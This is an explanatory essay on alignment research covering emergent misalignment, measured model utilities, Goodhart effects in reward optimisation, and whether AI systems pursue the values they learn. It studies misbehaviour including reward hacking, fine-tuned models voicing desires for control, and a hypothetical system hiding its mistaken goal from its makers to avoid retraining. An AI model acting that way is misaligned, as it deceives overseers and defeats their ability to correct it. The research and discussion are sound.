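If a model had a single concept of bad conduct, training it on different kinds of bad examples should change it in the same direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues found something close to this in 2025 in models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They subtracted the average activations behind aligned answers from the average activations behind misaligned ones. The resulting directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

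All three sets of examples consisted of people asking for advice and getting bad answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added insecure code to the comparison, and the agreement disappeared. In one model, the medical and financial directions had an average similarity of 0.77, but the medical and code directions had one of −0.04. They then tried removing directions from a model trained on bad medical advice:

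| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The direction from the same medical model | 1.30% |
| The direction from a model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the "misalignment" that one model had learned from code data more than tripled the misalignment that another had learned from medical data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction represents bad conduct.

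The form of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. They did the same with a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. Changing the form reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. If a model had simply learned that it should be bad, we would not expect the form of its examples to matter so much.

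These results don't necessarily conflict with Nadaf's. He compared how a model represents reckless and cautious speakers before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues compared the changes that fine-tuning makes. A model could have a shared representation of reckless speakers and still change in many other ways when it learns to write insecure code.

### How far a bad lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment also varies across prompts. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the fine-tuning examples. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73, so the fine-tuned models tended to behave worse on prompts that resembled their training examples. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Another language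 model scored the answers for harmfulness, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6, but this would more probably obscure a real pattern than create a false one.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the model adopts an evil character. It does count against a complete switch to that character, but it is consistent with a partial one, in which the character becomes more likely in every conversation, with the largest increase in conversations like those in the training data.

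Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread from one field to another. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of unsafe answers in the field a model trained on, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another field. In five models from four families and a wide range of training settings, the two rates roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

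where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The slope $\beta$ shows how readily the behaviour spreads. For a given pair of fields, most models lay near the same line, though predictions for a model left out of the fit were only moderately accurate.

Common restraints on training, such as penalising large weights, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of what it was trained on. Restricting training to the last few layers changed the slope more. For bad medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If both lines passed through the point where 50% of answers in each field are unsafe, a model with 90% unsafe medical answers would give about 79% unsafe do-it-yourself answers in the first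 case and 68% in the second.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained to give bad medical advice could in principle stay harmless on every other subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes harmful on other subjects too, and found the general one much easier to reach. It was more efficient, meaning that a smaller change to the model fit the training examples equally well, and more stable, meaning that small disturbances worsened the fit less.

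Description length may explain why a model trained to give bad medical advice can also start giving bad advice on other subjects. If the model already has a general representation of bad advice-givers, the broad rule is shorter than the narrow one. The broad rule only reverses something the model already does on every subject, while the narrow rule must also identify medical questions and keep the reversal from affecting anything else.

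Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and found that, among runs that fitted the advice equally well, none behaved noticeably better elsewhere. The search was limited because every run used the same examples and basic method. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the spread of misalignment by restricting which layers could change. The general solution therefore seems to be the first that ordinary training finds, but not the only one a model can learn.

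### Whether models have a concept of good and bad conduct

Much of the evidence supports some version of the view that language models have a broad concept of good and bad conduct, and that fine-tuning can shift them toward the bad. Training on bad car advice wouldn't lead a model to suggest bank robbery, and training on correct health advice wouldn't repair a model damaged by insecure code, unless something in the model connected the two in each case. People would also say that bad car advice, insecure code and bank robbery are all wrong.

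A language model's concept may be closer to "the kind of person who would say this" than to "wrong". The two concepts would usually give the same result, because villains in stories mostly do things that are wrong. They would give different results for a well-meaning official whose careful policy ruined a town, or a rude mechanic who did excellent work. Engineers need a concept that also works when nobody behaves like a villain. The published tests can't distinguish between the two concepts, because they mostly use questions that people with almost any moral view would answer the same way.

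Wang and colleagues found that different sets of bad examples led to different kinds of misbehaviour. For instance, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Together with the directions that failed to match, this suggests that models have several related representations that overlap a lot for obvious wrongdoing. This fits Steiner's worry that there are too many natural concepts of human values better than it fits the hope that there is only one.

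Emergent misalignment looks like a real case of the reversed preferences in Dana's example, where a system has the right information but acts on its opposite. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples made a model behave much worse, and around a hundred good examples reversed most of the change. The model probably knew what people consider harmful throughout, rather than forgetting and relearning it, and only the effect of that knowledge on its behaviour changed.

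Like the comparisons of representations, these experiments can't test whether minds in general would form such a concept, because the models learned about villains from human stories.

### Preferences that become more coherent

A model can know what people consider bad without having its own ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether models have such rankings. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Then they repeatedly showed 23 models two outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

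They summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. If outcomes $x$ and $y$ have average utilities $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ and variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the model should choose $x$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns standard deviations back into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

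The fit improved as models became more capable. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

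More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the main cause is overlap in the training data, so the trend may not be the convergence on human values that a believer in natural abstractions might hope for. Some of the rankings were also ones that few people would endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, more capable models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which they would gain power by force.

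Coherence is not evidence that a model's ranking is good, because reversing every preference would leave the number of cycles unchanged. Coherence does make it more reasonable to say that the model has a ranking at all, and the probes suggest that larger models compute something like a utility internally.

### How much the measured rankings depend on the method

The figure of ten American lives deserves some caution. Mazeika and colleagues didn't obtain it by asking GPT-4o that question. They fitted a curve for the utility of $N$ lives from each country,

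$$U(N) = a\ln N + b,$$

and calculated where the curves matched. One Japanese life has utility $b_J$, because $\ln 1 = 0$, so the equivalent number of American lives is

$$N = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_J - b_A}{a_A}\right),$$

where $a_A$ and $b_A$ belong to the American curve. When $a_A$ is 1, the utilities of a single life have to differ by 2.3 to give a rate of ten to one. When $a_A$ is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives will therefore seem to have extreme views about nationality, even if it has only a slight preference. That would still be a bias, but a milder one than the headline figure suggests.

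Forced choice can also exaggerate slight preferences. A model with no preference between two lives still had to pick one, and if an irrelevant detail usually determined its choice, the analysis would record a preference. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked "A" would correctly appear indifferent. This doesn't remove biases caused by the wording of the outcomes.

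Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Li and colleagues tested models with emergent misalignment on eight questions, adding random tokens to the end of each that left its meaning largely unchanged. They collected 30 answers to each version and averaged their harmfulness scores, which run from 0 to 100. For the four models they report, the average gap between versions of the same question ranged from about 51 to 74 points. These models were deliberately damaged, and ordinary ones are probably steadier. Still, a measured preference needs to hold across many rewordings before anyone treats it as a stable value of the model, so coherence under one standard wording isn't enough.

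Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny, when asked directly, that it prefers the people of one country to those of another. The same model could therefore yield at least two rankings of the value of lives, one based on its answers and one on its choices. Most people would endorse the ranking based on its answers, but the one based on its choices might have more influence on how the model acts as an agent, and a probe trained on those choices would find that ranking.

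## Whether a learned value concept survives strong optimisation

Researchers mostly test the value concepts in language models on ordinary cases, such as a baker who gives soldiers an extra bun. A powerful AI system that acted on such a concept would also face cases that nobody had imagined, and it would create some of them itself. A concept is robust if it still matches what people meant in those cases.

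### Unfamiliar cases and deliberate search

Some unfamiliar cases arise for reasons unrelated to the concept. When electric scooters appeared, for example, courts had to decide whether they were vehicles. Strong optimisation, by contrast, searches a huge number of possibilities for the one that scores highest under the concept. That possibility may score highest because it is very good or because its score is badly wrong, and the search does not distinguish between the two.

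Searching for the highest-scoring plans is therefore a harder test of a concept than checking random plans. Suppose one plan in every million is terrible but gets the top score under a system's concept of a good plan. A researcher who checks 1,000 random plans has only about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A system that searches a billion plans for the highest scores will come across about 1,000 of them.

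Two concepts can agree on every ordinary case and still differ widely in extreme ones. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Any line will do between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, giving to charity is good under nearly every moral theory, because people built the theories to fit such judgements. But taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might require filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might require everyone to sing songs of praise all day.

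### When errors follow a bell curve

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. Write $V$ for the true value of an option, $X$ for the proxy's error and $U$ for the proxy's score, so that

$$U = V + X.$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the chosen option a score of about 4.6.

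On average, only half of that score is real. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a high score is equally likely to owe its height to either. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u,$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the two standard deviations. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner has an expected true value of about 2.3. A system that could see the true values would have got 3.24.

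The proxy greatly overestimates the true value of the option it picks, but optimising it still helps. If the system searches a million options, the expected true value of the one it picks rises to about 3.4. So optimising an imperfect concept hard doesn't necessarily lead to disaster.

### When huge errors are more common

That conclusion depends on the bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are much more common. People's heights are light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, but their wealth is heavy-tailed. Formally, $X$ is heavy-tailed if

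$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

which means that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can remove the whole benefit of optimisation. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then under some mild further conditions,

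$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Options with extremely high scores are then no better on average than an option picked at random, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from a single huge error than from an unusually good option.

Suppose we change the errors in the example so that the chance of an error exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1, while true values still follow the bell curve.

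| Options searched | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With 1,000 options and heavy-tailed errors, the winner scores about 56 on average, and almost all of that is error. With two options, the heavy-tailed proxy does slightly better than the normal one, so a mild test would not reveal this problem.

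This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares the new probabilities $P$ with the old ones $Q$:

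$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can't guarantee a good result when errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could behave normally almost all the time but, with probability $c/t$, produce an answer with a reward of about $t$. This would raise its average reward by about $c$, however large $c$ is. As $t$ grows, such answers become so rare that the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The chatbot would then get a high average reward without being any more useful than before.

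Such a chatbot is only one of many that would score well, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more probably produce a different one. A reward with an upper limit would also rule it out, but limits can cause harm themselves. For example, a trading program with a fixed maximum and minimum reward has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

They proved a much more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit.

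That result depends heavily on the proxy's error being independent of the true value. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about every option whose true value is below −1 or above 1, and its errors on the options in between are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. These errors are light-tailed, but a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent option. As the score rises further, the expected true value stays below 1 instead of growing without limit. Optimising for a learned concept can therefore fail to find the best options even if the concept scores those options correctly.

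Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that dependence between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. The counterexample suggests that this can't hold for every form of dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which more optimisation makes things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range of outcomes, in which optimisation stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail but becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

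### What the hypothesis would have to claim about errors

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that an AI system's concepts will be approximately the same as ours. How much this helps depends on where the remaining differences are. The theorems about natural latents measure differences in bits, averaged over the cases the agents expect. If two concepts of "acceptable" disagree about one outcome in 1,000, knowing one concept's verdict leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the other's. By that measure the concepts are nearly identical, but a system choosing among a million outcomes could exploit about 1,000 disagreements.

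To be useful here, the hypothesis would have to imply that the differences stay small in extreme cases, or at least that very large ones are extremely rare. It would also have to rule out harmful kinds of dependence, in which the options with the largest errors tend to be mediocre or bad. None of Wentworth's three claims implies this. His view that natural abstractions are roughly discrete comes closest, because it would leave a system with no slightly wrong concept to adopt. But he allows that different minds may draw the edges of a concept slightly differently, and strong optimisation tends to select options near those edges.

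Optimisation can also destroy the regularities that made a concept natural. In a forest, oak leaves and oak bark occur together because nobody gains anything by separating them. A system rewarded for every oak its cameras recognise by the leaves could hang plastic leaves on poles, and the leaves would then no longer reliably occur with bark.

A concept with many separate signs should be harder to satisfy with a fake, provided that the system's concept really uses them all. If the concept of an oak also covers bark, roots, acorns and growth over many years, the easiest thing to produce that passes every check may be a real oak. The equivalent signs for "a good life" are less clear, since people disagree about many of them.

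### Over-optimised reward models

Reward models are the best place to look for evidence, because developers already optimise against them. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and then optimised against the proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their result, saying that the gold reward at first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and later declined.

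Heavy tails don't obviously explain that decline. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. A chatbot that gave the best text they found in 1% of its responses would have a large KL divergence of about 13, but would raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

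Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of true value, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. Text that exploits a reward model may have features that people dislike. This is only a conjecture, and a better search might still find heavy tails.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of human data. In their model, a proxy learned from $M$ comparisons can't improve the true reward by more than

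$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a typical request. Taking the best of 1,000 options corresponds to a $K$ of about 5.9, which gives a limit of 3.4 standard deviations. This is close to the 3.24 that a perfect proxy achieves in the example above.

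The second term in the formula sets a limit that depends on the amount of data, so more search can't make up for a lack of data. The limit rises very slowly as data is added. Even if every response were relevant, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Experiments fit this fairly well. Aouad and colleagues used proxies of different sizes to choose among up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any amount of search. For the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The data therefore show strongly diminishing returns but don't establish the exact formula. Finding the peak also required the gold model, and we have no such model of human values.

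Better agreement with human judgements doesn't guarantee a better target for optimisation either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing models. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the immediate ones produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

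One example is a writer trained with a judge that had learned to reason. The judge agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of the fixed pairs, up from 60.0% before its own training. The writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, which comes from chess, a writer at 803 would beat one at 501 about 85% of the time. A second writer, trained with the untrained judge, was far behind at first but had a rating of 542 at the point in training where the first had fallen to 501.

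The gold model is a trained network that matched readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, so a falling gold rating may not always mean worse stories. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the difference in their results may not be due to reasoning. A smaller follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive.

The general pattern of over-optimisation is better established. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it recurs across alignment methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the one before.

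A defender of natural abstractions could object that a reward model isn't the best concept available, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons, while a large language model may have a much richer concept of what people want. Larger judges did tend to produce better writers in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, which gives the objection some support. But none of these studies optimised directly against a concept found inside a capable model, so we don't know whether such a concept would withstand optimisation better.

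### What approval means when nobody is watching

A reward model at least represents something about human judgements. Even this is doubtful for the quantum-field system in the thread on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. That system could match every verdict an overseer gave in training by tracking sound waves or a computer's memory. People are not basic objects in its model, so its trainers can't simply tell it to defer to the overseer.

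What an AI system learns to track will depend on what is easiest to specify in its own model of the world. A person would find "what someone thinks of the plan" much simpler to specify than the vibrating air that carries their words. In a model made of quantum fields, a patch of air or a piece of computer memory may need little more than a set of coordinates, while a person's considered opinion would need an enormous description. A system with such a model would also already predict the air's behaviour, which an ordinary system would have to learn from scratch.

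Once the overseer has gone home, a system that had learned to track the memory would favour plans that put the right pattern into it, whatever else those plans did. The system might never make a false prediction. Its concept of approval had always referred to the state of the memory, and the trainers had no reason to notice.

One participant thought somebody could always be present to supervise the system. That might work for a slow assistant, but not for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second or whose plans are too complicated for a person to judge. Constant supervision would also give the system a reason to mislead the supervisor.

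Another suggestion was that a system able to simulate people could consult a simulated philosopher, which might be as good as consulting an uploaded human mind. Someone would still have to specify which part of the simulation was the philosopher and how to read off the answer. However, a system trained to predict books would get a lot of practice at reading words out of its simulations, so it would be more likely to translate the philosopher's answer into usable words. It is still unclear how the system would handle questions that nobody ever answered.

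The same participant argued that the trouble comes from near-omniscience, not from alien concepts. A system with ordinary human concepts could also learn to look up where a verdict was stored, given enough knowledge of the world, while a system with strange concepts and limited knowledge would have to model the overseer. This seems right about the most exotic part of the story, and it makes the quantum system a poor guide to systems that can't predict the air in a room. But the general problem doesn't require omniscience, since the tank detector that learned about the weather also had it.

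### Goals that outlive a model of the world

Even a concept that refers to the right thing may stop referring to it when the system's world model improves. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent defines its goal in terms of one ontology, and the goal is no longer well defined when the agent adopts a better one.

One approach he considered is to look for a mapping between the old model and the new one that preserves how the world responds to actions. If $P(s \mid s')$ is the weight with which a new state $s'$ corresponds to an old state $s$, the agent can translate its old utilities by averaging:

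$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s P(s \mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

Suppose an agent wants to reach the last section of a corridor that it thinks has four sections, then discovers that there are five. The mapping might count the new fifth section as the old fourth, and split each of the new middle sections between the old sections nearest to it. The resulting goal is sensible only because the two corridors have similar structures.

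The diamond-making system described earlier faces such a crisis when its model of physics replaces atoms with protons, neutrons and electrons. The obvious reply is that the new model still contains carbon atoms, now represented as groups of six protons surrounded by electrons, and they still bond in the same ways. The system also has a practical reason to keep track of how the old model maps onto the new one, since otherwise it would lose all the chemistry it knew.

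The former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who recalled Yudkowsky's optimism about this example said Yudkowsky expected researchers to solve the problem as they made AI systems more capable. Yudkowsky apparently compared it to riding a bike, which people don't forget how to do, but the employee had thought the problem hard and absolutely critical.

Yudkowsky's reported view is convincing for carbon, but less so for a concept like "human", because people already mean somewhat different things by the word and would disagree more if technology could produce variations on humans. The same difficulty has already arisen with "death". For most of history, the heart, breathing and brain stopped at nearly the same time, so nobody had to say which of them mattered. Ventilators made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped functioning,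 and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that such a patient could count as dead. With better physiology, the committee could have determined exactly which organs had failed, but they would still have had to decide what to count as death.

An AI system that had learned the human concept of death from 1900 would not have found an answer hidden in it. The system could predict what a committee would decide, or ask one. Strong optimisation would produce many more cases like this, because it would quickly create new technology and use it in ways people had never considered.

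### Whether value is fragile

How bad any of these failures would be depends on whether the fragility of value thesis is true, that is, whether losing even one essential part of human values would make the future nearly worthless. In Yudkowsky's examples, a system that understood everything about human values except boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. One that left out people's wish for contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a happy life. One that left out consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

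Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's objection that these examples are all quite specific ways for values to be slightly different. Removing consciousness altogether is not a small error. The examples show that some errors would be disastrous, but not that most small errors would be.

The harm from leaving something out of a learned value concept depends on whether other good things can substitute for it. Suppose a good life needs ten ingredients, and a system must divide one unit of resources among them. If the value of each ingredient is the square root of the amount allocated to it, and the total value is the sum, then the best plan is to allocate a tenth to each, for a total of about 3.16. A system whose concept omits the tenth ingredient would allocate a ninth to each of the others and get exactly 3, or 95% of the best possible. If the total value is instead the product of the ten amounts,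 the same omission reduces it to zero. Human values probably combine both patterns, since more music can partly make up for less painting, but nothing makes up for having no conscious experience.

Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong measure of value may correlate closely with true value among familiar possibilities, but a powerful system searches a much larger set. If the correlation breaks down there, the option with the highest measured value is no better in expectation than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. This argument has the same form as the result about heavy-tailed errors and needs a similar assumption, because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation would break down.

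*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a model of an agent that optimises for outcomes. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the agent has a high probability of causing a catastrophe when it optimises over a large enough range of possibilities. Whether real systems resemble the model depends on how accurate their concepts are for unusual outcomes.

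Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument seems to apply equally to people. Some of his friends would be happy with a life inside an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard, optimising for their values might destroy nearly everything of worth. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

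Defenders can reply that people would converge on similar values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith points out that this is a strong and convenient empirical claim that still needs a defence. Defenders can also suggest that values saturate, so that people who already have plenty of what they want for themselves begin to care more about others. But if saturation protects us from one another's slightly different values, engineers might be able to build AI systems whose values saturate too.

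Carlsmith himself thinks that many people would do far better with such power than a system with arbitrary goals would. If he is right, a good future doesn't require exact agreement, and the argument from extremal Goodhart proves too much. AI systems might still not be close enough, but "slightly wrong" is too vague to support a prediction of disaster. Researchers need to say which differences matter and how large they are.

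### Whether good conduct needs a robust concept

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent can behave well without a concept of value that withstands every possible search. On his view, the danger comes from building an agent that aims to find whatever gets the highest evaluation. An agent that cares about what the evaluation is meant to measure has no reason to look for mistakes in its own judgement.

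A father who wants his daughter to be happy surely has some errors in his idea of what that means, and a clever enough search could find something that fits the idea perfectly but would horrify him. But he just thinks of a few things she might enjoy, such as a trip to the beach, rather than searching every possible event for the one that fits best. If he heard of a hypnotist who could convince him that she was happy when she was miserable, he would avoid the hypnotist, because fooling him wouldn't make her happy.

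This explains how people can act well with imperfect concepts, and it undermines the idea that alignment requires a flawless definition of value. But a more capable system will usually consider more plans. If it compares a million sincere plans for making someone happy and picks the one it rates highest, it will still tend to pick one whose merits it has overestimated, even if it isn't looking for errors to exploit.

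A system that knew how its errors were distributed could allow for this. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, an option with a score of 4 has an expected true value of about 1, while one with a score of 56 has an expected true value of about 0.05. The system would choose the option with the lower score and treat an extremely high score as a sign of a mistake. However, it would need a good estimate of how often its concept fails in unfamiliar cases, where it has the least evidence.

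Others accept that an AI system's concepts may be odd but doubt that optimising for them would produce a worthless result. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considered the scenario in which a system replaces people with whatever best fits its concept of "human". He compared the replacements to uploaded minds, which would differ enormously from biological humans but might still be human in the ways he cares about. He wasn't sure we should dismiss a future dominated by systems that care about a strange version of humanity.

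It seems possible that the humans such a system created to replace us would have worthwhile lives if its concept of a human includes thought, feeling and relationships, and much less likely if the concept is closer to Hibbard's smiling dolls. A concept learned from millions of books about people would probably include much about thought, feeling and relationships. Even so, the people alive today could lose their lives, since a system that wanted more of its own kind of human would have no special reason to keep the existing ones.

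## Making a system pursue the value concept it has learned

A con artist who preys on lonely people may understand loneliness better than most counsellors, but he uses that understanding to get money because that is what he wants. An AI system could likewise have an excellent concept of human values and use it only to predict or manipulate people.

Greater intelligence would not by itself make a system pursue the values it has learned to understand. Suppose a few mislabelled training examples have left a system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It understands that its makers wanted something else. It could tell them about the mistake, but it predicts that they would then retrain it and that it would make fewer paperclips. It judges plans only by how many paperclips they produce, so it does not tell them.

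People who share Yudkowsky's outlook often say they always expected advanced systems to learn what people want but not pursue it. His early writing is less clear on this point. In 2008 he described the real problem as one of communication, because no set of training examples could fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". On that account, a system goes wrong because it has learned the wrong concept.

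The two views are compatible once we consider timing. Developers can shape a system's goals only while it is too weak to resist, so they can't make use of an accurate concept of "good" that it learns later. Language models make this less worrying because they learned many fuzzy human concepts while they were still bad at much else. But people can't say clearly what they would call good after long reflection, so it's hard to tell whether any system has learned what that is.

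### Attaching a goal to an existing concept

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* describes how things could go right without any special method:

1. Developers train a system to predict a huge amount of unlabelled data.
2. The system forms a simple internal representation of human values, because this helps it predict people.
3. Developers train it further on a smaller amount of feedback about what people want.
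4. The easiest way for the system to do well on the feedback is to use the representation it already has, so human values become its goal.

One reviewer of the essay explained the last step by imagining a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points at one power outlet, then another. You conclude that he means power outlets. "Places where you shouldn't stick a screwdriver" fits both examples equally well, but you didn't already have that concept.

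Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance that this whole path works in the short term. That matches his estimates for its two parts, 70% and 10–20%, which multiply to 7–14%.

Wentworth halved the figure for the long term because people will go on building more powerful systems, and a lucky success gives them no method to repeat. They would have to ask the first system to help align the next without being sure that the first was aligned. If it was, Wentworth thought, it would be close to ideal for the job, but if it only tried to look good, it would design a successor that was even better at looking good.

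The reviewer with the power outlets thought 10% was much too high. He expected that if the path worked, it would be because people had solved several further problems by trial and error, such as noticing when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. He thought work on those problems should start now.

### Good plans and plans that raters approve

Feedback records what somebody approved, chose or said, so it is only a proxy for what is good. When raters make mistakes, the concept "what raters approve" fits the feedback better than "what is good" does, so training favours the concept of rater approval.

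Wentworth proposed using fairly poor feedback. If it is noisy enough, the system may never discover that modelling the raters would work better, and will keep using human values as a proxy for the feedback. But the feedback must still be good enough for the system to learn that human values fit it better than cruder concepts do. He admitted that there may be no amount and quality of data that meets both requirements.

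A small example shows what the window depends on. Suppose raters label plans as acceptable or unacceptable. In 2% of the plans there is a harm the raters can't see, so they judge those plans acceptable. They also make random mistakes on 5% of all labels. The system has three candidate concepts: "good", "approved by raters" and "makes people smile". "Makes people smile" conflicts with both of the others on 20% of plans and matches "good" on the rest.

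Assume that the system halves a concept's initial probability for every extra bit in its description. A simpler concept then starts with an advantage of $k$ bits. If it disagrees with a better-fitting rival on a fraction $d$ of plans, and raters slip at rate $e$, the rival overtakes it after about

$$n = \frac{k}{d\,(1-2e)\,\log_2\frac{1-e}{e}}$$

examples. With some invented but reasonable advantages, this gives:

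| What happens | Advantage to overcome | Disagreement | Examples needed, 5% slips | Examples needed, 30% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" overtakes "makes people smile" | 20 bits | 20% | 26 | 200 |
| "Approved by raters" overtakes "good" | 100 bits | 2% | 1,300 | 10,200 |

With careful raters, the system favours "good" between about 26 and 1,300 examples. With sloppier raters, both limits rise by the same factor, so developers can use more data but also need more. To increase the ratio between the limits, they would need to make the raters' systematic errors rarer or make "approved by raters" harder to describe. Public collections of human preferences often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, which would exceed the upper limit for both careful and sloppier raters. Real training only loosely resembles this calculation, but more feedback of the same kind should still push a system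 towards the raters' actual standard.

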